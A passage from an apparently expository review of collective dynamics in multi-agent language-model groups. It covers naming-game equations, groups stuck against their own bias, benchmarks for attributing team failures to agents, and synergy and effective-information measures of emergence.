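dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term counts agents that leave memory k because they play another game, and the double sum counts agents that arrive at it. Physicists call this a mean-field equation because each agent in effect plays against the average of the group. If an agent with memory i plays the first word with probability q_i, both players choose it with probability q_i q_j, both choose the other word with probability (1 − q_i)(1 − q_j), and the probabilities of mismatches are calculated the same way. All the q's come from the table, so the equation adds no information about the group beyond the agents' dispositions. Simulated groups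 above a certain size behave as the equation predicts.

The table therefore already contained the group's preference, but it can't be found just by reading the table, because which entries matter depends on which memories the group creates. Working that out requires running a simulation or solving the equation.

The method works because the game is small. If agents choose among ten letters instead of two words, each game has 100 possible results, and there are about 10 billion possible memories an agent could have. When agents write free text to one another, their possible memories can't be listed this way. So for most real groups, nobody can write down the complete disposition, even though it exists.

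### Groups that stay opposed to their own bias

Even the complete table may not determine the outcome, because the outcome can also depend on the group's starting point. Flint and colleagues used the equation to check whether an agreement would survive a small disturbance. In Llama groups, agreement on "White" is unstable, so a few agents with different memories can start a shift to "African". This kind of instability could explain why Llama 3.1 groups in the letter game gave up Q without any committed agents. In GPT-4o groups, agreement on either word is stable. A large group that starts with empty memories ends up agreeing on "African", but one that had already agreed on "White" would stay with it.

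In their study of nine models, which added a bias h to the majority force β, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often groups can get stuck like this. They used 100 pairs of opinions, from "capitalism" and "socialism" to "pizza" and "pasta". The agents had no memory, as in the experiment with k and z. For one pair, groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that began evenly split always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 70% of the agents began with "biological sex classification", some runs went one way and some the other. When 90% did, virtually every group stayed with it.

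Under the tanh rule fitted to these models, a group can remain opposed to its own bias if β is above 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. Suppose h is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split picks the favoured opinion 69% of the time. But if 94% of the group holds the other opinion, the agent also picks that one 94% of the time, and the group stays where it is. If h is 0.3, the agent picks the favoured opinion 77% of the time at an even split, and the group returns to its bias from any starting point.

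By this criterion, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs in Gemma 3 27B, about 60% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% in GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the boundary on 20 pairs for each model by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The boundary separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the favoured side. Changing the prompt wording moved some pairs across the boundary, so the percentages are approximate.

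De Marzo and colleagues use "collective misalignment" for any of these states in which a group opposes its own bias, including one where the group ends up preferring pasta. They estimated h from agents that were shown a list of other agents' opinions, so h is not a single-agent baseline, and the percentages don't show how often groups contradict what their members would say alone.

The experiments show that a group can have a memory that none of its members has. Agents that never change their answer can switch a group to the opposite opinion, and for some pairs the group keeps that opinion after those agents leave. Two groups with the same model, prompt and number of agents can therefore hold opposite opinions because of what happened earlier. The information is in the list of current opinions that the program shows every agent, but testing the agents one by one would not reveal why the two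 groups differ.

### Who caused the consensus?

A common test of whether someone caused an outcome is to ask whether it would have happened without them. When 50 agents all agree, none of them caused the consensus under this test, even though it consists entirely of their choices, because if any one agent were removed, the other 49 would still agree.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this result by considering smaller groups as well. It imagines that the members join one at a time in random order and credits each with what its arrival adds, averaged over all possible orders. For agent i in a group of n, this is

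φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of agents without i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is what that set can achieve by itself.

Suppose three agents decide by majority vote, with v(S) = 1 if the set S has enough votes to win and 0 otherwise. If the agents are added one at a time, the second completes the majority. Each agent is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3 of the credit. These shares depend only on the voting rule, so even an agent that votes against the winner gets 1/3. If only votes cast for the winner count, a 2-to-1 vote gives each agent in the majority 1/2 and the dissenter nothing, while a unanimous vote gives each agent 1/3.

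The Shapley value always gives interchangeable agents equal credit, so fifty identical copies get 1/50 each. These shares are known before the agents interact, so although they are fair in a sense, they can't show which agents mattered in a particular run.

Some moves matter more than others. Suppose that 50 agents with β = 2 and no bias start evenly split. When the first agent changes sides, the split becomes 26 to 24. Under the rule, its new side then has about a 61% chance of winning the lasting majority, up from 50%. In a group of 1,000, the first switch raises the chance only to about 52.5%. Once everyone agrees, the final opinions don't show which agent switched first, so finding that switch requires a record of the whole run.

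Even with the record, it would be odd to hold the first agent responsible. It had the same disposition as the other 49 and happened to be the one whose random draw came out that way. Replacing it with another copy would not change the odds for the next run, but editing something all the copies share, such as the model or the prompt, would. In the invented game, M wins in large groups because every agent uses 0.6 after a mismatch. If that number were 0.4, Q would win.

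### Finding the agent behind a failure

A failure should be easier to trace to one agent in a working team, where agents have different roles and every message has one author. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this called Who&When. It contains logs of 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents that tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. The task is to read each log and name the agent and the step responsible for the failure.

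Zhang and colleagues trace a failure to the earliest decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would turn the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs to identify these mistakes. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table of film rankings. At step 16, another agent used the table to compare two top-ten lists but left out *Demon Slayer*. This was the decisive mistake, but it became visible only at step 19, when the team answered five instead of six.

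In 2025, language models were poor at identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. In the original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. In a newer method, Deng and colleagues have a model work out which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps forward to the failure. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) feed the log to a model and train a small network to find the faulty step from the model's internal activity. Both teams also used Who&When Pro, a larger successor to the original tests, with errors that researchers inserted deliberately.

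| Method | Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results of Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When | not measured | 41.6% |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Jin and colleagues, after training on part of the test | Who&When Pro | not measured | 91.4% |

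Most of the improvement seems to come from these methods, since stronger models do little better when they only read the log. GPT-5.6 Luna found the faulty step in 27% of the Who&When runs from automatically built teams and 18% of those from a hand-built one. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports no consistent improvement with model size. Long logs are especially difficult. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which isn't limited to teams, six recent models located the error in at most 63.2% of short science runs and 26.8% of long software runs.

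The high scores on Who&When Pro call for some caution because a program can spot the inserted errors without tracing what caused the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that processed each step separately. It found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that record the agents' reasoning, evidently because the inserted errors read differently from normal steps. These two systems supply many of the runs behind the step scores in the table, but Deng and colleagues' 85.4% for agents comes from 89 runs of other systems.

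The task in another test, Aegis, is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Xu and Gao found that always blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only an exactly correct list counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

A better method would still face a problem with the definition of a decisive error. Suppose two agents independently supply wrong figures, and either one is enough to make the answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues allow the later steps to be adjusted "to ensure correctness", so correcting the first figure also removes the second error, and the whole failure is attributed to the first agent. Jin and colleagues rerun the team from the corrected step. If the second agent then repeats its mistake, neither correction alone rescues the run, so there is no decisive error. The rerun is also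 partly random, so the same step could be decisive on one attempt and not on the next.

Other failures can't be traced to any one agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 runs by teams of agents, in which poor coordination and flawed system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models. If no agent was assigned to check the answer, a wrong answer may get through even though every agent followed its prompt exactly, and a method that must always attribute failure to an agent will still blame one of them.

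### From safe agents to a safe group

Developers mostly test models one at a time, so the safety of a group often rests on an inference:

1. Each agent behaves safely when tested.
2. The group consists only of these agents.
3. So the group behaves safely.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) reject this inference in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. They write that the parts' behaviour, whether good or bad, doesn't always produce effects of the same kind in the whole. This is part of their definitions and they don't test it, but the experiments above help to show where the inference fails.

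Testing an agent alone leaves out the situations that other agents create. A more thorough test could, in principle, include every such situation.

Even that would not always be enough, because some harms appear only when many agents' choices are combined. An agent that says "his" in one round of a naming game has done nothing wrong, whatever is in its memory, but if thousands of agents settle on "his" every time, the group is biased. An examiner could approve all 1,365 entries in the table one by one and miss this bias, unless they also calculated what a group of such agents would do. So a harmful group outcome doesn't imply that any one agent was unsafe.

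The inference from individual agents to the group does hold for rules about single actions. If no agent ever deletes a file without permission, in any situation, no group of them will either. That condition is difficult to meet because it must hold even when 49 other agents tell an agent that permission isn't necessary.

A safe group also does not show that its members are safe. If three agents each answer 10% of questions wrongly and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is wrong only 2.8% of the time, so the group can pass a test that each member would fail. Three copies that make the same mistakes are still wrong 10% of the time. A group's choice may also not reveal its members' preferences. When 24 Llama agents agree on "gay", their agreement does not show that each of them, asked alone, leans towards "straight".

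## Synergy as a measure of what only the group carries

Synergy is information about a group that is available only from several agents taken together. Researchers can calculate it from a record of what each agent did, without a theory of why. This makes it attractive as a test of emergence in language models, because it is hard to establish why a model acts as it does. But the test gives odd results in simple cases, including settled conventions like the one in the letter game.

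### Splitting information into parts

When two agents both reveal something about a target, such as the group's next result, mutual information measures the total but doesn't show how much of it either agent would reveal alone. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, treats the agents as sources and splits that total by where it can be found. Unique information is available from only one source, redundant information is available from either source, and synergy is available only from both together.

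In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) compare the sources to a pair of eyes. Either eye alone can see colour, so that information is redundant, but full depth perception requires both.

For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the equations are

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn,

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁,

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂.

One can measure the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. The decomposition therefore needs an extra rule, and a common choice is the minimum rule for redundancy:

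Red = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}.

The other three parts follow by subtraction.

Suppose two agents each play 0 or 1 at random, and the target is 1 if their digits differ and 0 if they match (an "exclusive or"). Given only one agent's digit, the target is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each digit alone carries 0 bits about it. The two digits together determine the target, so they carry 1 bit about it. The redundancy and the unique information are both 0, so the whole bit is synergy.

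Suppose the agents are copies that always play the same random binary digit, and the target is that digit. Each agent alone reveals the full bit, so a second agent adds no information. The redundancy is 1 bit and the synergy is 0.

### Three tests of emergence

Synergy can be used to define emergence by taking the group's future as the target. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) call a macro variable causally emergent if it carries information about that future that no single agent's current state carries. Apart from noise, the macro variable must depend only on the agents' current states, so it can't add information to the full set of states, but it can reveal more than any one state does. They prove that such a variable exists if and only if the agents' current states carry synergy about their joint future.

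Riedl and Rosas describe three ways to test for this. One of them, the test of *emergence capacity*, doesn't need a macro variable. It calculates the synergy for every pair of agents, with their current states as the sources and their joint state a little later as the target, and reports the median.

The *unique-information criterion* tests a particular macro variable V. If X_t is the list of all agents' states at time t, and ℓ is the time lag, V is emergent when

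Un(V_t; X_{t+ℓ} | X_t) > 0.

This is Rosas and colleagues' definition in symbols. It is the most rigorous of the three tests but also the hardest to use, because it requires the probability of every possible transition from one joint state to the next. Ten agents with two possible states each have 1,024 joint states and over a million possible transitions.

The third test, the *practical criterion*, only asks how well V predicts itself, compared with how well the agents predict it one at a time:

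Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+ℓ}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+ℓ}).

Suppose two agents each play a random digit every round, but in half of all runs their digits always match, and in the other half they always differ. Let V be whether the digits match. V's current value gives 1 bit of information about its next value, while either agent's digit alone gives none. So Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 bit.

At the other extreme, suppose N locked copies all play 0 in half of the runs and all play 1 in the rest. If V is the shared digit, it again predicts its own next value perfectly, but so does each agent's digit alone. Ψ is therefore 1 − N bits, or −9 bits for a group of ten.

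A positive Ψ is enough to establish causal emergence as Rosas and colleagues define it, but a negative one is inconclusive. If all N agents carry the same piece of information, the formula subtracts it N times, which can hide synergy elsewhere in the group.

Rosas and colleagues tried the test on the Game of Life. They set two moving patterns, such as gliders, on a collision course on a small grid and ran the game for 1,000 steps. V was the list of pattern types present. Ψ was 0.58, because the types at the start predicted the types at the end much better than the individual cells did.

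Rosas and colleagues also use the phrase "downward causation", which in their sense can be an ordinary rule with two inputs. For example, if an agent plays 1 whenever the two agents' last digits differed, the relation between the digits predicts its move, but neither digit does so alone. They say that their theory concerns prediction and has no connection with Chalmers's strong emergence, which concerns what one can deduce. The theory doesn't fit the usual definitions of weak emergence either.

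### A settled convention scores low

Once a group in the letter game has settled on F, its letters no longer vary, so Ψ is 0 within that run. Across the 40 runs with F and J, the final letter varied and carried 0.97 bits. But each of the 24 agents carried all 0.97 bits, so Ψ = 0.97 × (1 − 24), or about −22 bits. Ψ is also 0 for the groups that chose M every time.

Any one agent reveals the group's letter completely, so a combination of agents can reveal nothing more, and the negative score here isn't hiding any synergy. Riedl and Rosas require synergy for emergence, so a settled convention is not emergent by their criterion, although social physicists treat it as a standard example.

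One could fault either the measure or the example, but there is a case for keeping both, because the group has synergy while it is reaching agreement and redundancy afterwards. Suppose three agents choose between two letters at random, and in the next round all three adopt the majority's choice. Let V be the majority letter. V in the first round predicts V in the second perfectly, which is worth 1 bit. Each agent's own first choice matches the majority three times in four, which is worth 0.19 bits, so Ψ = 1 − 3 × 0.19 = +0.43 bits. One round later, all three play the same letter, so each agent's choice alone predicts V perfectly, and Ψ = 1 − 3 = −2 bits.

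Agents can get the same score without interacting. If the three agents ignore one another and each keeps repeating its first random choice, the majority letter still persists, and Ψ is again +0.43. Two such agents score the full +1 bit when V is whether their digits match. V persists because each agent repeats itself, and it combines their choices only because the observer defined it that way. Riedl and Rosas similarly warn that when the individual terms in Ψ vanish, a positive score reflects the choice of macro variable rather than synergy.

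So a group can score below zero even though its agents reached agreement by interacting, and a group whose agents never interact can score above zero. This is a reason not to define emergence in groups of agents as synergy, though it doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong or that conventions aren't emergent. Synergy is more useful for detecting differences among agents that complement one another, and even then one has to compare the score with that of agents that have no contact.

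### The guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a game in which agents fail if they all behave alike. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After every round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group.

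Suppose the target is 87. If all ten agents guess 8, the sum is 80, which is too low, and if they all guess 9, it is 90, which is too high. Agents that react identically will alternate between the two indefinitely. They succeed if, for example, seven guess 9 and three guess 8, but they can't discuss who should guess which number. According to Riedl, groups of people can reliably solve this game by developing specialised roles.

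There were three versions of the prompt:

- **Plain.** Agents were to guess the midpoint of the range that the feedback left open.
- **Persona.** Each agent also got a different character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who loves classical music.
- **Theory of mind.** Agents kept their characters and were also to think about what others might guess and adapt their own guesses to complement the group. The name is the psychologists' term for reasoning about other minds.

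Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each prompt, and 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3). For the calculations, he subtracted an equal share of the target from each agent's guess and sorted the results into two bins. The macro variable was the group's error, the sum of the guesses minus the target, and the lag was one round.

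He compared the scores with several null models. One shuffled the record of each game in blocks of two rounds, moving all the agents' guesses together. Another swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any lasting roles. A stricter one, the functional null, used simulated agents that halve the range mechanically and never coordinate. Such a group can solve the game only if the target is divisible by the number of agents.

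The evidence for Ψ is strong only when the groups are considered together. Only about 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl combined the p-values of all the groups, the result was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Both findings can hold if many groups scored slightly above the null and hardly any scored far above it. After he removed time trends and subtracted the null, the median score was 0.07. It was significantly above zero with each prompt, though the evidence was weakest for the theory of mind prompt (p = 0.02).

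Emergence capacity gave stronger results for individual groups, but the null made a great difference:

| Emergence capacity, GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with p below 0.05 (two bins, shuffled null) | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value with three bins, time trend removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
| p-value with three bins, functional null | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

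The plain and persona groups look the most synergistic with the shuffled null, but only the theory-of-mind groups pass with the functional null. Riedl considers the functional null the better test of coordination between agents, and attributes the 0.99 to sparse data. The theory-of-mind groups were also the only ones with a significant Ψ when he used just the first ten rounds (p = 0.028). Among so many tests, though, p-values of 0.025 and 0.028 are modest evidence.

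The prompts had a clearer effect on roles and alignment. A separate statistical model showed that some agents consistently guessed higher or lower than others, or changed their guesses at a different rate. These differences were more common with personas and most common with theory of mind. The guesses of three agents, taken together, predicted the group's next error only in the theory-of-mind groups (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), but the third agent's guesses added almost no information beyond the best pair's. Riedl concludes that these groups were stable because pairs of agents had aligned with the same signal, which is closer to redundancy than to synergy.

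The roles in the theory-of-mind groups weren't entirely spontaneous either, since the prompt told agents to consider others' roles and complement them. But it didn't assign roles, so the agents still had to work out who would guess high and who would guess low.

Results varied across the other four models. Groups of small Llama agents solved the game 5.5% to 14% of the time, depending on the prompt, and usually got stuck overshooting in one direction and then the other. Groups using the other three models succeeded 51% to 75% of the time. The joint test of emergence capacity was significant for all four models. The joint test of Ψ was significant for the large Llama and Qwen3, but not for Gemini (p = 0.66) or the small Llama. Qwen3 tended to reason in endless loops about the inconsistent feedback until Riedl added a line to its prompt telling it to repeat its last guess when that happened.

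### Does synergy help the group?

Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a GPT-4.1 group would succeed, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). A one-unit increase in either quantity multiplied the other's odds ratio for success by about 1.27 (e^0.24).

In the game, if the sum is too high, the agents all need to lower their numbers, which is redundancy. But if they all lower them by the same amount, they overshoot, so they also need to make different changes that add up to the right amount.

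The finding is a correlation, and game length could bias it. Groups that fail play longer and so have more time to develop synergy, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore used only the first ten rounds and weighted the results to account for the roughly 23% of groups that had already finished. He also estimated whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy. The estimate was positive but just missed significance (p = 0.053), and the overall success rate of GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

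### Which redundancy, which variable, which lag?

Critics can object that the amount of synergy depends on the chosen rule. Suppose the target is 1 only if both agents play 1. Each agent then carries 0.31 bits about the target, and the two together carry 0.81. The minimum rule gives a synergy of 0.5 bits. For the same case, Riedl and Rosas get 0.31 bits with a measure that counts only what could be disclosed about the pair without revealing anything about either agent individually.

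The problem is worse when the agents ignore each other. Suppose two agents each keep repeating their own random binary digit, chosen independently. In the test of emergence capacity, the target is the pair of next digits. Each agent carries 1 bit of information about the target, and together they carry 2. The minimum rule gives 1 bit of redundancy even though the digits are independent, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. Another rule, BROJA, assigns each agent 1 bit of unique information and finds no synergy.

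Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the minimum rule can find redundancy between unrelated sources, and treat it as an upper limit on redundancy. The equations for two sources can be rearranged as

Syn = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + Red,

so the rule also gives an upper limit on synergy. Riedl's earlier paper calls it the conservative choice for estimating synergy, but by this equation it is the most generous one. His main analysis used a related rule, which takes the minimum separately for each outcome of the target, and in the example with the repeated digits it also gives 1 bit of synergy.

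Researchers usually reply that the rules often agree in practice and that studies should report more than one. Riedl and Rosas now recommend a second rule from a different family that could contradict the first. Ψ avoids the problem because it uses only ordinary mutual information.

Synergy also depends on what one counts as a part. In the exclusive-or example, the parts are the two agents' digits, but one could instead use whether the digits match and what the first digit is. Whether the digits match is enough to determine the target, so the 1 bit of synergy becomes 1 bit of unique information. Mediano and colleagues reply that emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts, so it should change if the parts do. That seems right, and the dependence on parts causes little trouble with agents because they are already separate units with separate prompts.

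The choice of macro variable matters more, as the example of agents that only repeat themselves shows. The lag also affects the result. If two agents' digits keep the same relation, matching or differing, with probability 0.9 from one round to the next, Ψ is 0.53 bits at a lag of one round, 0.32 at two and about 0.01 at ten. Riedl chose a lag of one round because groups in the guessing game tend to swing back and forth from round to round. He also tried a second macro variable, the weighted combination of guesses that varied the most. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to justify such choices by theory and to report at least one alternative for each.

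### Short records and large groups

Unrelated variables can look related in a short record. By a standard approximation, two unrelated binary variables show an average of 1/(2n ln 2) bits of mutual information over n observations. Ten rounds contain nine pairs of consecutive rounds, so the false mutual information is about 0.08 bits. For ten agents, Ψ adds one such term and subtracts ten, which makes it about 0.7 bits too low. Emergence capacity is biased upward instead. Its target has four possible values, and the same approximation gives nearly half a bit of synergy between unconnected agents.

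To deal with this, Riedl smoothed the counts and subtracted the median score of the shuffled data. This helps, but the corrected values for single groups still ranged from −2.5 to 4.9. A macro variable with two bins can't carry more than 1 bit, so the highest scores must come mostly from the correction. The block shuffle also breaks up each agent's own habits along with the coordination between agents, so a score above that of the shuffled data may partly reflect habit.

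A complete decomposition becomes impractical as groups grow. Two sources give four pieces of information, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give more than seven million. Testing pairs avoids this but misses any synergy that needs at least three agents. For example, if the target is whether an odd number of three agents played 1, no pair of them carries any information about it. Ψ can detect such cases and needs only one more term for each extra agent, but each added term can subtract the same redundancy again.

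Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct Ψ by adding the excess back. Information that all N agents share should count once, so the first correction is

Ψ₁ = Ψ + (N − 1) × Red_all,

where Red_all is the redundancy common to all N agents. Further corrections deal with redundancy in smaller subgroups. For N locked copies, the first correction gives (1 − N) + (N − 1) = 0. A settled convention therefore no longer scores far below zero, but it still doesn't count as emergent.

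Sas and colleagues tested the correction on ten simulated birds, with the flock's centre as the macro variable. When the birds circled in a tight formation, the average score rose from −1.39 to 0.66. In a looser flock, it rose only from 0.63 to 0.78. For schools of ten real fish filmed in a shallow tank, the average rose from −0.01 to 0.98. They concluded that the original measure had missed emergence in both the tight flock and the schools.

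The correction brings back the choice of a redundancy rule, however, and Sas and colleagues used the minimum rule. If every agent carries the same amount i about the macro variable's future, the corrected score becomes

I(V_t; V_{t+ℓ}) − Ni + (N − 1)i = I(V_t; V_{t+ℓ}) − i.

The corrected measure is positive whenever the macro variable predicts itself better than a single agent predicts it. Ten fish that ignored one another and each kept to its own speed would get a positive score, because their current average speed predicts their next average better than the speed of any one fish does. The corrected measure therefore misses less emergence but is no better at showing that the fish respond to one another. With all the corrections in place, the tight flock scores higher than the loose one. Sas and colleagues describe this as emergence driven by redundancy, and want more simulations before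 drawing a firm conclusion. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that locked behaviour is the opposite of emergence.

### Feedback as a hidden coordinator

In the guessing game, every agent receives the same feedback, "too high" or "too low", so the agents may move together because they are all responding to it. Riedl accepts much of this. He writes that the agents can't observe individual peers and so couple to the group's overall result, and he describes the public history of feedback as a coordination device.

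A shared signal can also produce synergy between agents that have no contact. Suppose the program puts the same random digit, 0 or 1, into two agents' prompts every round. One agent always plays it. The other plays it in half of the runs and plays the opposite digit in the rest. Whether the agents match then stays fixed throughout a run, and neither agent's digit alone reveals it, so Ψ = +1 bit. To an observer who doesn't see the prompts, the agents would appear to coordinate perfectly.

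Mediano and colleagues explain that measures computed from purely observational data show only which variables predict others. The measures support causal claims only if the probabilities come from interventions and a few further conditions hold. Riedl randomly assigned prompts to groups, so differences between groups with different prompts are evidence of what the prompts caused, but the synergy measured within a group still shows only prediction.

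The best reply to the objection is the comparison with the functional null, whose simulated agents follow the same feedback without coordinating. The theory-of-mind groups did better than this null, though not by a wide margin. The agents' own guesses also produce the feedback, unlike the random digit, which comes from outside the group, so one agent's guess can change what the others do next. Replaying feedback from a different group would show how much this loop matters. Even if it matters a lot, the game doesn't meet the strict definition from social physics, because the feedback gives agents information about the whole group.

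### Synergy and training

None of these scores shows whether a behaviour came from training. Mediano and colleagues point out that every quantity in the theory depends only on the joint probabilities of the group's current and later states. Two agents that learned to complement each other from text about teamwork would therefore have the same synergy as two that worked it out during the game, if both pairs made the same moves with the same probabilities.

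Training can create high synergy. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) applied measures from the same family to single artificial agents that learned by trial and error to land a spacecraft or make a robot walk, treating each agent's artificial neurons as the parts. In most tasks, causal emergence changed in the direction associated with higher reward, and its level early in training predicted how well the agent would eventually do. The agents were small neural networks, not language models.

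In the guessing game, the prompt included the halving strategy and, in one condition, a request to complement the other agents. The models had probably also learned from training how people divide up work. A score above the functional null suggests that the agents combined these elements in a way that mechanical halving doesn't explain.

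## Whether the group level has laws of its own

Synergy concerns how information is spread across agents. Other measures compare a detailed description of the group, which lists every agent's state, with a shorter one that keeps only a macro variable. If the shorter description predicts the macro variable's future as well as the detailed one does, or links causes to effects more reliably, one might say that the group level has laws of its own, even though every step still follows from what single agents do.

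### Effective information

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, imagines an experimenter who sets a system to each of its n possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the state that was set and the state that followed:

EI = H(next state) − H(next state | state set).

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to each of A, B and C with probability 1/3, and once in D it stays there. A, B and C might be three versions of a deadlock that a group moves between, and D might be an agreement it never leaves.

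If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that the system was set to A, B or C still leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, and knowing that it was set to D leaves none. So

EI = 2 − ¾ × 1.585 = 0.81 bits.

Grouping A, B and C into a single state, "deadlock", leaves two states, deadlock and D, each of which always leads to itself. The experimenter sets each state half the time, and EI is 1 bit because the current state fully determines the next. Hoel calls the gain of 0.19 bits causal emergence. With eight states, seven of which move at random among themselves, EI is about 0.54 bits before grouping those seven and still 1 bit after.

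Hoel splits EI into two factors:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Determinism is high if each state reliably leads to one next state, and degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same next state. In the four-state example, grouping lowers log₂ n from 2 to 1 but raises determinism from 0.41 to 1, while degeneracy stays at 0. Hoel compares this to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct messages so that each one gets through reliably.

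### The 2025 version

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) drops the factor log₂ n from EI and keeps only determinism minus degeneracy. The factor is larger for the detailed description, which always has more states, so it can hide a gain from grouping them. For example, if eight states form two blocks of four and the system moves at random within its block, EI is 1 bit both before and after grouping each block into one state, but the new score rises from 0.33 to 1.

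The new version also follows a path of successive groupings, rather than searching for a single best scale, and measures how much each grouping adds to the score. If the gains are spread over many steps, the system has high "emergent complexity". *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the analysis from one path to all possible scales.

Three small groups of agents that choose between two letters show the effect of the change. Two of the groups come from the discussion of Ψ. One consists of three conformists that adopt the last round's majority letter, and the other of three repeaters that each keep their own. In the third group, one agent repeats its letter and another picks its letter by coin toss every round.

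| Group | Macro variable | EI, detailed | EI, grouped | 2025 score, detailed | 2025 score, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conformists | Majority letter | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Three repeaters | Majority letter | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A repeater and a coin-tosser | The repeater's letter | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The original version detects no emergence in any of them. The 2025 version detects it in the conformists, where the eight possible states lead to only two, and not in the repeaters, which got a positive Ψ although they never interact. Both results seem right, but the 2025 version also detects emergence in the last group, whose agents don't interact either. The score rises there because the macro variable leaves out the coin. So a gain in this score is no better evidence than a positive Ψ that agents influence one another.

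### Closure

A less demanding question is whether the macro variable can do without the detail. A macro variable is closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the past of every agent does. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, describe such a variable as a dynamical system "in its own right". They measure how far a variable falls short of this by the information that the detail adds. If X is the full list of agents' states and V is the macro variable, this is

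D = I(past of X; V_{t+1} | past of V).

V is dynamically independent when D is 0. One can search for group-level variables by trying many candidates and keeping those with the lowest D. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had already proposed this approach for a related measure. As of early 2024, Barnett and Seth's framework had been applied only to linear systems, according to *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024).

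*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares closed variables to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on what individual electrons in the chip are doing. To identify the computation a closed variable carries out, the paper uses an ε-machine, which is the smallest model that predicts a process as well as possible. Each state of the machine groups together all the possible histories of the process that give the same predictions.

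A macro variable is *computationally closed* if one can obtain its machine by merging states of the detailed machine. This is not possible in general, and when it isn't, one has to build the model of the whole from scratch. Rosas and colleagues prove that any closed variable that depends only on the agents' current states is also computationally closed. The reverse doesn't hold, because a computationally closed variable can still leave out something that matters for its own future.

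### The balance of opinion

The opinion groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied, in which an agent picks the plus side with probability P(m) when the balance of opinion is m, are a good test case. If k of N agents are on the plus side, then at the next step

P(k → k + 1) = (1 − k/N) × P(m),

P(k → k − 1) = (k/N) × [1 − P(m)].

The first line is the chance that the program picks an agent from the minus side and the agent chooses plus. (An agent doesn't see its own opinion, which changes the numbers slightly but not the argument.) With 30 of 50 agents on the plus side and β = 2, the plus side gains a member with probability 0.28, loses one with probability 0.19, and otherwise stays the same size.

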